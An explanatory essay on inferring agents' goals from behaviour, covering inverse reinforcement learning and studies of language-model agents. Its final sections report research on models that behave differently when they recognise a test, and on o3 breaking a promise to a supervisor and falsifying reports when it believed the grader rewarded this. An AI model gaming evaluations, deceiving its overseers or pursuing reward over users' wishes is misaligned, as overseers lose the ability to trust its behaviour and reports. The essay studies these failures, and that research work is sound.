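Zheng and colleagues count relevant variables with a matrix of derivatives, J_u, which has a row for each task and a column for each state variable. An entry is nonzero if the variable affects the task. If ŝ = φ(s) are the model's variables and û is its rule for computing the scores, the chain rule gives

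J_û = J_u J_{φ⁻¹}.

Their Proposition 2 gives conditions under which each task depends on at least as many variables in the model as in reality. Theorem 2 adds a sparsity constraint, which requires that J_û has no more nonzero entries than J_u. The variables that the model uses for task k are then, after reordering, an invertible function of the true relevant variables and of nothing else:

ŝ_{π(I_k)} = h_k(s_{I_k}),

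where I_k lists the variables relevant to task k and π is the reordering. In the example, the constraint rules out the model with x + z and z, because it uses two variables where one is enough.

The theorem recovers the relevant variables only as a group. If food and temperature both matter, the model may represent them as two mixtures, as long as neither includes an irrelevant variable such as the paint. Overlapping tasks can help separate the relevant variables. If one task depends on food and temperature and another on temperature and wind, the model variable used for both tasks must be a function of temperature alone.

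The observer needs measured scores here, as in the theorem about the table. The chain rule above holds only if each photograph has the same score in the model as in reality.

### A model that is sparser than the truth

The observer can't check the constraint directly, because it compares the model with the truth and the observer doesn't know how many variables are really relevant. Instead, the observer can search all the models that fit for the one with the fewest nonzero entries. The true variables also form a model that fits, so the chosen model can't have more nonzero entries than the true one and therefore meets the constraint.

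However, a model that fits the data may have fewer relevant variables than the true one. Suppose the score is x − y², so that food and temperature both matter. A model with the variables x − y², y and z fits the photographs and the scores equally well, but its score depends on only one variable, which is the score itself. The observer would not learn from this model that the picnic's success depends on food and temperature. The same substitution works for any score that always rises with one of its variables, and with several tasks a model can often make each score a separate variable.

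Proposition 2's assumptions exclude this model. One condition is that the derivatives of the score vary enough from state to state. The model meets this condition, because the derivatives with respect to food and temperature are (1, −2y), which points in different directions for different values of y. The other condition concerns the product of J_u, at several states, and a fixed matrix that is zero exactly where J_{φ⁻¹} is always zero. This product may be nonzero only where J_û is. For food and temperature, the fixed matrix has rows (a, b) and (0, c), with a, b and c all nonzero. The second entry of the product, b − 2yc, would have to be zero for two different values of y. The model violates the condition because this is impossible when c is nonzero.

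Zheng and colleagues describe this condition as mild. But the condition relates the model to the unknown truth, so the observer can't check it. In this example, it also rules out the model that a search for sparsity would choose.

Randomness in the scores can remove the problem. Suppose food raises the average score, while uncomfortable temperatures make scores vary more from one picnic to the next. No single variable can then summarise both effects, so every model that fits must use at least two variables for this task. A model that uses exactly two recovers the right group.

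### An independence step the theorem doesn't need

Zheng and colleagues write that they don't assume the state variables are independent of each other, unlike earlier work on a related problem. Yet near the end of their proof, they state that the relevant and irrelevant variables are independent.

Theorem 2 holds without this step. The proof already shows that the true relevant variables depend only on the model's relevant variables. The two groups are the same size and φ is invertible, so by linear algebra the model's relevant variables depend only on the true relevant ones.

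The independence step also supports the claim that the true irrelevant variables don't depend on the model's relevant ones, but this claim can fail even if the variables are independent. Suppose food (x) and paint (z) are independent, only food affects the score, and the model's variables are x and x + z. The model's one relevant variable is exactly the food, as the theorem guarantees, so it contains no information about the paint. But its other variable still contains information about the food, which has to be subtracted to recover the paint.

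A second task that depended on the paint would prevent this. The model would then need three nonzero entries where the true model has two, so the constraint would rule it out.

### Simulated features and pictures of cats

Zheng and colleagues tested Theorem 2 on data simulated with a neural network, with a randomly chosen fifth of the state variables made relevant. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few variables and reconstructs the data from them. They replaced the exact constraint with a penalty on the links between variables and tasks. They measured success by R², the share of variation in the true variables that the estimated ones account for. R² was high for the relevant variables and low for the irrelevant ones.

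The high R² suggests that the network didn't reduce the relevant group to the score alone, since one number can't usually predict several features. The low R² is harder to interpret because it is a fair test only when the simulated features are independent. If people took less food on cold days, for example, food and temperature would predict each other even in a perfect reconstruction.

Zheng and colleagues also generated pictures of cats, with "tasks" such as wearing eyeglasses, a hat or a tie. With the sparsity penalty, the model could add the item and change little else, but without the penalty, irrelevant features such as colour changed too. In a similar trial with a dog that played ball and read a book, leaving out the penalty sometimes produced a different dog. These pictures illustrate how features can be separated, but a hat is an attribute of the picture, not a goal of the cat.

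Even a perfect list of relevant features doesn't show what the agent wants. Food would be on the list whether the agent wanted to eat it or get rid of it.

### Why behaviour fixes rewards only partly

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give a less trivial example of ambiguity in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

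Most recent work avoids the zero reward by assuming that agents choose better actions more often but not always. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, which sets how much the agent cares about the future. The long-run value of action a in state s is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a),

and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a). A zero reward no longer explains everything, because in a state where all the actions lead to the same place, it predicts that the agent chooses among them at random.

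Economists justify this model by assuming that the agent has private reasons that vary from one occasion to the next. Machine-learning researchers assume instead that the agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two assumptions give identical probabilities for every sequence of states and actions, so behaviour alone can't show which is right.

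The noise narrows down the reward but doesn't determine it. For any function Φ of the state, the reward

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

produces the same behaviour as r. The change lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves the choice probabilities as they were. No other rewards fit. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

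where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Once we choose V, the behaviour therefore determines the reward, and any two rewards that fit must differ by a term of the form above. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved this characterisation, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) had already studied the same lack of identification in the economists' version.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions. It proves that with a fixed number of steps, the only additional freedom is to change the reward for combinations of state and action that have probability zero. The paper also considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. With n recorded trajectories, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but only for the combinations of weights that affect behaviour.

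### One driver, three rewards

Suppose a driver starts at home and can take the park road or the post-office road. Each leads to the place it is named after, where the driver then stays for good. With γ = 0.5, all three of these reward functions fit the same behaviour:

| Action | Likes the park | Dislikes the post office | Enjoys the park road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the park road | 0 | 0 | 1 |
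| Take the post-office road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the park, per step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the post office, per step | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In the first column, staying at the park forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. The park road is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the post-office road is worth 0, so the driver takes the park road with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. The park and post-office roads are worth 0 and −1 in the second column, and 1 and 0 in the third. The difference is 1 in all three columns, so the probability is the same.

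The first column becomes the second when Φ is 1 at home and 2 at both destinations, and it becomes the third when Φ is 2 at the park and 0 elsewhere.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which reward is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. In the example, always going to the park beats always going to the post office by exactly 1 under each reward.

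*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes work on Google Maps that used 110 million trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Recommending routes on existing roads mostly requires comparing policies in one environment, which helps explain how inferred rewards can be useful without being identified.

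### Moving the roads

The three rewards can lead to different behaviour once the roads change. The table gives the probability that the driver takes the park road after various changes, assuming the driver knows about them.

| Situation | Likes the park | Dislikes the post office | Enjoys the park road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original roads | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Toll of 1 on the park road | 50% | 50% | 50% |
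| Park road now leads to the post office | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Post-office road now leads back home | 55% | 38% | 55% |
| Original roads, but γ = 0.8 | 98% | 98% | 73% |

All three predict the same response to the toll, because it subtracts a known amount from the reward and doesn't change where the roads lead. Their predictions differ when a road leads somewhere new. Diverting the park road shows whether the driver enjoys the road itself, and diverting the post-office road shows whether the driver dislikes the post office. Watching the driver under the original layout and both diversions would determine the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which has no effect on behaviour.

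The general argument is that each environment gives its own equation for the same reward. If P₁ and P₂ average over the next state in two environments, π₁ and π₂ are the policies and V₁ and V₂ the values, then

log π₁ + V₁ − γP₁V₁ = log π₂ + V₂ − γP₂V₂.

Each combination of state and action gives one such equation. If there are enough equations and the environments differ in the right ways, they determine V₁ and V₂ up to a shared constant, and hence the reward. Cao and colleagues prove this for two sufficiently different environments, or for one environment and two discount factors. A second environment isn't enough for the driver example because the driver has a real choice only at home, which leaves too few equations.

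Rolland and colleagues (2022) turned this into an exact test for several experts who share a reward but differ in their surroundings or their patience. The test is a necessary and sufficient condition on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors. Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments, and show that for a fully rational agent, a few well-chosen experiments reveal the reward as completely as behaviour can.

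Differences in patience are less informative for this driver. The last row of the table separates a liking for the park road from the other two rewards, but not a liking for the park from a dislike of the post office. A known deadline works similarly. If only one step remains after the drive, a liking for the park and a dislike of the post office both predict the park road 62% of the time, while a liking for the road itself still predicts it 73% of the time.

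All these methods assume that the reward stays the same, which may not be true. Two drivers in different towns may want different things, and a driver who meets a diversion may change plans for reasons unrelated to where the road leads.

### Choosing one reward by assumption

An observer who can't change the environment usually adds an assumption that selects one reward. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In a model of engine replacement, for example, the anchor action might be doing nothing. The number of unknown rewards then equals the number of independent choice probabilities, so exactly one reward fits.

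Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". Suppose the driver really likes the park, but an economist sets the reward to zero for the post-office road and for staying at either destination. The only reward left to estimate, for taking the park road, comes out as 1. The economist has recovered the third column of the table instead of the first. The fit is perfect, but if the park road were diverted to the post office, the economist would predict that 73% of drivers would still take it, when only half would.

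*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* widens the choice of assumptions. Instead of the reward for one action, the observer can fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state,

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where the observer supplies the weights μ and the target g. The observer can sometimes take the target from data. If another dataset records average outcomes for people who behave in the same way, those averages can serve as g. After estimating the choice probabilities, the observer has to solve only one linear equation to find the reward. With a different target, the same behaviour gives a different reward, so the method depends on having a good reason for the target.

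Assumptions about which features are relevant can also help to identify a reward. If the observer knew that the driver's reward depended only on whether the car was at the park, the second and third columns would drop out, and the reward would be unique up to a constant. Zheng and colleagues' theorem lets an observer find the features that affect a measured score, but the driver may care about something else.

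Shehab and colleagues allow the reward to change over time and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the recording, extending each period back as far as a single reward can explain the behaviour. They prove it finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time. This comes close to dividing a recording into tasks, with a new period wherever the goal changes. But the algorithm places each change, counted from the end, at the earliest moment any explanation allows, so the real change may have come later. It also needs the choice probabilities at each time step, which in practice takes many recordings that follow the same timetable.

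None of these methods tests whether the agent is pursuing a reward. Setting V to zero in the reward formula gives r(s,a) = log π(a|s), which rewards each action according to how often the agent takes it. This reward fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The methods would therefore infer the same rewards for a driver who chose roads by spinning a wheel with 73% of its area marked "park" as for a driver who cared about the destination and took the park road equally often. Data from a second environment could distinguish the two drivers, because a diversion would not change how often the wheel landed on "park".

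### When the agent may be irrational

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. The planner can include any bias or mistake, and the observer sees only the policy.

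Many pairs of planner and reward then fit any behaviour perfectly. A rational planner with reward R gives the same policy as a planner that minimises its reward and has reward −R. A third planner carries out the observed policy whatever its reward, so any reward fits. In a fourth pair, the planner is rational and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else.

For the driver, let R be the reward for each step at the park, with all other rewards zero, and suppose that the chance of each road is proportional to exp(Q/σ) instead of exp Q. A large σ means that the driver makes many mistakes, and a negative σ means that the driver favours the worse road. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the park road is

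R/σ.

R/σ must equal 1 to match the observed 73%. A driver with R = 1 and σ = 1 fits. So does a driver who likes the park three times as much but makes more mistakes (R = 3, σ = 3), and one who dislikes the park but tends to choose the road they like less (R = −1, σ = −1).

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out the last explanation by preferring simpler ones, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra instructions. A planner that outputs the policy regardless of the reward needs little more than a description of that policy, and every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy. These degenerate pairs are therefore at most a fixed number of instructions longer than the simplest pair that fits. A realistic account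 of a person's particular desires and biases may well be longer.

The "fixed number" leaves some room for objection, because the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a suitable programming language. But choosing the language for that reason would be an assumption about the agent, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer has to make some such assumption.

More environments help with the ambiguity in Φ but don't solve this problem, because reversing the planner and the reward together gives the same behaviour on every possible road layout. More environments can rule out some of the other degenerate pairs. For example, if the driver abandons the park road when it stops leading to the park, that rules out a fixed reward for taking that road.

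A weak assumption about errors settles the sign. If the driver does better than chance at getting what they want, σ and R are both positive. Few people would object to this assumption about a picnic, but it is less safe for someone who buys cigarettes on 73% of shopping trips and says they want to stop. An observer could read those purchases as what the person wants or as a failure to resist temptation, depending on how the observer thinks people make mistakes.

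The observer could also measure a person's errors in a setting where the reward is known. Someone who plays a game for cash prizes presumably wants to win, so the observer can use their moves to estimate how often they make mistakes. The observer can then assume that the person makes similar errors elsewhere. That may be reasonable for slips of attention, but a person can play a game well and still be bad at resisting cigarettes.

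### Goals and beliefs together

An agent's behaviour also depends on what it believes. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a pizza-delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination. The drone sets the pizza down in traffic, though its goal is correct. An observer who assumed the map was correct would conclude that the drone's goal was to leave pizzas on highways.

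Economists usually rule this out by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from the data and concentrate on the reward. Rawat and Rust also describe a case in which economists could infer beliefs by treating the reward as known. The economists could reasonably assume that a tennis server wants to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how professional players thought the direction of their serves affected their chances.

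When both are unknown, beliefs and goals can compensate for each other. Suppose the driver thinks that each road leads to the place on its sign with probability q, and otherwise to the other place. The logarithm of the odds becomes

(2q − 1)R/σ.

Even if we know σ = 1, many combinations of R and q give the observed 73%. The driver may like the park and trust the signs (R = 1, q = 1), or like the park twice as much but partly doubt the signs (R = 2, q = 0.75). The driver may also dislike the park and think the signs are the wrong way round (R = −1, q = 0).

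An observer could tell these explanations apart by giving the driver an accurate map, provided the driver believes it. The first driver would still take the park road 73% of the time, the second would take it 88% of the time, and the third only 27%.

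## What actions reveal about the goals of language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model reads a description of the situation and picks the next action. Inferences about such an agent's goal are easier to check than inferences about a driver's, because nobody can look up what a driver really wanted. An experimenter can write a goal into the agent's instructions, record what it does, and check whether an observer can infer the instructions from the actions.

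### Guessing the assigned profile

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, ran this check on Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The agent explored grid worlds where it met guards, merchants and prisoners and could pick up loot. They instructed it to follow one of 36 profiles, each pairing one of four motivations with one of nine belief systems. The motivations were wealth, safety, wanderlust (exploring as much as possible) and speed (using as few actions as possible). The belief systems came from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which classes characters as good, neutral or evil and as lawful, neutral or chaotic.

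After filtering, the data contained 10,338 games and about 1.2 million steps (which the paper calls "sequences"), or about 116 per game. Starace and Soule trained neural networks on 70% of the games, using the profiles as labels, and tested them on held-out games. The networks identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but the belief system only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

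The difference comes from how many profiles can explain the same action. An agent after wealth keeps collecting resources, and over a hundred steps this forms a pattern that the other motivations don't produce. But an agent that helps a stranger may be lawful good and acting from duty, neutral good and acting from compassion, lawful neutral and following a rule, or true neutral and keeping a balance. Cruelty has fewer explanations, so the network recognised chaotic evil agents 59% of the time and lawful neutral ones only 23%. Adding more moral choices hardly helped, as the accuracy of an older type of network rose only from 19% to 23% when Starace and Soule raised the share of squares with a value-testing encounter from 30% to 81%.

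These figures describe how well the networks recover instructions, which may not be the same as goals. In one game, a warden offered a "chaotic evil" agent power over helpless prisoners. The agent reported the abuse to higher authorities, and the scoring system gave this choice 0.9 out of 1 for fitting its profile. Starace and Soule suspect that the model's safety training causes such choices. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) similarly question whether a model told to play a deceptive character intends to deceive or is only following instructions in a story. In the second case, all 36 agents had the same goal, to play their assigned parts.

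The filtering probably also made classification easier for the networks. Starace and Soule kept only games that scored at least 0.7 for consistency with the profile, a score that is a common effect of the profile and the behaviour. This removed games in which the agent drifted from its instructions, which would be the hardest to classify.

The networks also did much worse when a different model played the agent:

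| Model playing the agent | Motivation identified | Belief system identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

For Llama 3.3-70B, the network labelled 99% of the games "lawful good". A blind judge found that the models played their roles about equally well, so poor role-playing doesn't explain the drop. The networks' inputs included the wording of the agent's actions and questions, and Llama 3.3-70B's questions averaged 40 words, against 14 for Llama 3.1-8B. The networks had apparently learned how one particular model expresses greed or caution.

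### Accuracy and identifiability

It is tempting to conclude that motivations are identifiable and belief systems are not, but neither conclusion follows.

The near-perfect score shows that four motivations left clearly different records in these games. It doesn't show that an observer without labels could have found the four groups or known what they were. The score also depends on there being only four candidates. An agent that collects treasure because it expects someone to check its bag might leave the same record as one that wants wealth. If the assumptions allow both motivations, the motivation isn't identifiable, but the networks' score wouldn't change, because the test included no agents that expected a check.

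The low score measures guesses about single games, so it doesn't show that belief systems are unidentifiable. Two groups can be distinguishable in principle even when one short record rarely shows which group an agent belongs to, as with the drivers at the junctions. A classifier's mistakes also can't show that two belief systems produce the same distribution of behaviour, since a better classifier might not make them. For example, the older networks never got above 24%, but a different design reached 34%.

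In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to infer, from simulated pedestrians' routes, what kinds of places each pedestrian likes and which places each one wrongly believes are closed. The simulator supplied the true answers for training, and they do not claim that an observer could identify beliefs and desires without those answers.

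### Comparing actions with an internal map

A wrong turn is ambiguous even when the goal is known, because the agent may not be pursuing the goal or may be mistaken about where it is. With a language model, researchers can look for the mistake in the model's internal activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in grids with walls, with the whole grid shown to it as text. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to read the contents of each square from the activations. The probe got about 70–75% of the squares right. They then found the best move on this decoded map and compared it with the model's actual move.

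On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

That is plausible, but the 58% is hard to judge without a baseline. In an open grid, a step upwards is a good move whenever the goal is above the agent, as it is for a little under half of all pairs of positions. Many of the model's mistakes would therefore count as good moves even on a map with the goal in a random place. Walls make this less likely, and in the most maze-like grids the figure was only 37%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the decoded one, at about 87% against 82.5%. When Arghal and colleagues edited the activations, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. The probe can decode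 a map from a single layer, but nobody has shown that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

In another experiment, Arghal and colleagues observed behaviour that suggested a goal nobody had assigned. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards it. An observer who saw only the moves might infer that collecting keys was one of the model's goals. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The decoded map can't settle whether collecting keys was a goal, because it shows the agent's beliefs about where objects are, not its preferences among them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studies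 the same model, considers the further possibility that an agent with accurate beliefs and suitable preferences may still fail to act on them.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

An observer may care less about naming the goal than about predicting what the agent will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far past behaviour determines this. Their assumptions favour the observer, who knows what the agent is maximising and can measure it. The agent always picks the action it expects to do best, and it correctly predicts the results of its actions in the original setting. The observer doesn't know how the agent thinks the world works outside that setting.

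One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original data, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of them and B for half. For everyone else, each treatment works a third of the time. Suppose every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The AI has never seen how the other 60% of patients would respond to treatment if their blood pressure were healthy, so it might believe that a treatment would cure anywhere from none to all of them. It might therefore put A's success rate anywhere from 40% to 100%, and B's anywhere from 20% to 80%. Its estimate of A's advantage over B could be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points.

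More generally, let q be the share of patients who already had healthy blood pressure, and δ the advantage of A among them. In the worst case for A, the AI believes that B would cure all the remaining patients and A would cure none. In this example, Bellot and colleagues' theorem therefore says that the observer can rule out B exactly when

qδ > 1 − q.

With δ = 0.5, this requires more than two thirds of the patients to have had healthy blood pressure already, so the new setting has to be mostly familiar before past behaviour rules anything out. Data from several environments narrow the range. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, no record of its past behaviour lets the observer rule out either treatment.

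This reverses the problem of inferring the driver's rewards, where the observer knew where the roads led but not what the driver liked. When the observer is uncertain about both the effects of actions and the agent's goals, the limits get wider. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, which covers at least 90% of the patients that the record counts as cured. The lowest possible advantage for A then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nothing connects the AI's idea of health with the recorded one, the lowest possible advantage falls to −1, which is no constraint.

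### Agents that recognise a test

For a deployed model, the new setting is often just ordinary use after testing. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what tests can establish about a model that may recognise them. The argument compares candidate accounts of the model, each of which specifies how it would act in every possible situation. It makes three assumptions:

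- The tests cover a finite set of interactions.
- Some candidates can respond to a cue that is correlated with testing, such as a phrase in the instructions.
- Two different candidates act identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the model's replies, averaged over the cues the model might receive. Every factor is the same for both candidates, so their records have the same distribution and no test of this kind can distinguish the candidates.

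The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption. This assumption can hold even for a model that never detects a test, for example one that misbehaves only in response to a single question that nobody asked. The usual remedy is random sampling. If testers draw 3,000 cases at random from ordinary use and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But this reasoning fails if the model can tell the test cases from the rest.

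In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, agents have to cross a bridge over lava. Guardrails are always visible in tests but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

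Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. It did so perfectly on new questions. But when the announcements were reworded, it gave the intended answer in only 16% of 2,880 cases, so it had learned to recognise particular wording rather than the situation. The experiment proves that such a model can exist but provides little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

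The argument weakens as tests become harder to recognise. Let I be the information, in natural units, that the model's cues carry about whether it is in a test or in use, with the two equally likely. Let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any action or set of actions. Santos-Grueiro shows that

V ≤ √(2I).

Suppose the only cue appears in 55% of tests and 45% of ordinary cases. Then I is about 0.005, and any action can be at most about 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests. Testers could get closer to this case by building tests from real conversations. But a 10-point limit is too loose if even one disastrous action in a thousand is too many. The argument could also be weakened by other evidence, such as records of the model in use, readings of its internal states, or knowledge of its training that rules out one of the candidates.

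### Changing what the agent believes

When two goals lead to the same actions, an experimenter can sometimes separate them by changing the agent's beliefs. OpenAI trained its o3 model partly by reinforcement learning. An automatic grader scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model that aims to score highly behaves like one that aims to do what users or developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made these two aims lead to different behaviour. The full paper is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

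They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and guides. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code, and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. If R is the share of answers in the first style, the measure is

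gap = R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

A model that uses the first style out of habit does so equally often in both copies, so its gap is 0. The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader and −1 for one that always follows users.

Changing a model's beliefs about one party at a time didn't show which party it was trying to please. Højmark and colleagues had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it read that EU law required a certain style, it inferred that the leadership would want that style too, and adopted it. Putting two parties in direct conflict rules out the explanation that the model follows one party because it thinks the other would agree.

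In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without the tool. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run, which included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise, based on about 300 runs per figure.

| Version | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
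|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's second copy kept its word 91% of the time, but the first copy shows how much this honesty depended on what the model believed about the grader. Someone who watched only the second copy might conclude that the model valued honesty. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

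The late version might simply have learned the documents' contents better. To check, Højmark and colleagues also tested conflicts between users, leadership and EU law over harmless questions of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Better learning of the documents should have affected both kinds of gap.

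They also tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader. They may be right, but without independent evidence an observer couldn't tell whether the method or the training had failed. A small gap is also ambiguous, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task.

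Højmark and colleagues change the agent itself and watch what it does, whereas Doering and colleagues edit a belief inside the network that predicts a pedestrian, for example by marking a café as closed. The edited network's prediction is right only if the causal graph behind it is right. Training an agent on the documents, however, produces a new model, so Højmark and colleagues have to assume that nothing relevant has changed except the beliefs.

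The agent also has to accept the new beliefs. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and sided with the developer. The researchers therefore used training documents instead, but they are unsure whether the method will keep working on models capable enough to notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

Even a large gap doesn't distinguish between some goals. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might seek it only to keep further training from changing some other goal. Both would follow the grader in these experiments. We would expect them to behave differently only if they believed that no grader could affect them any more.
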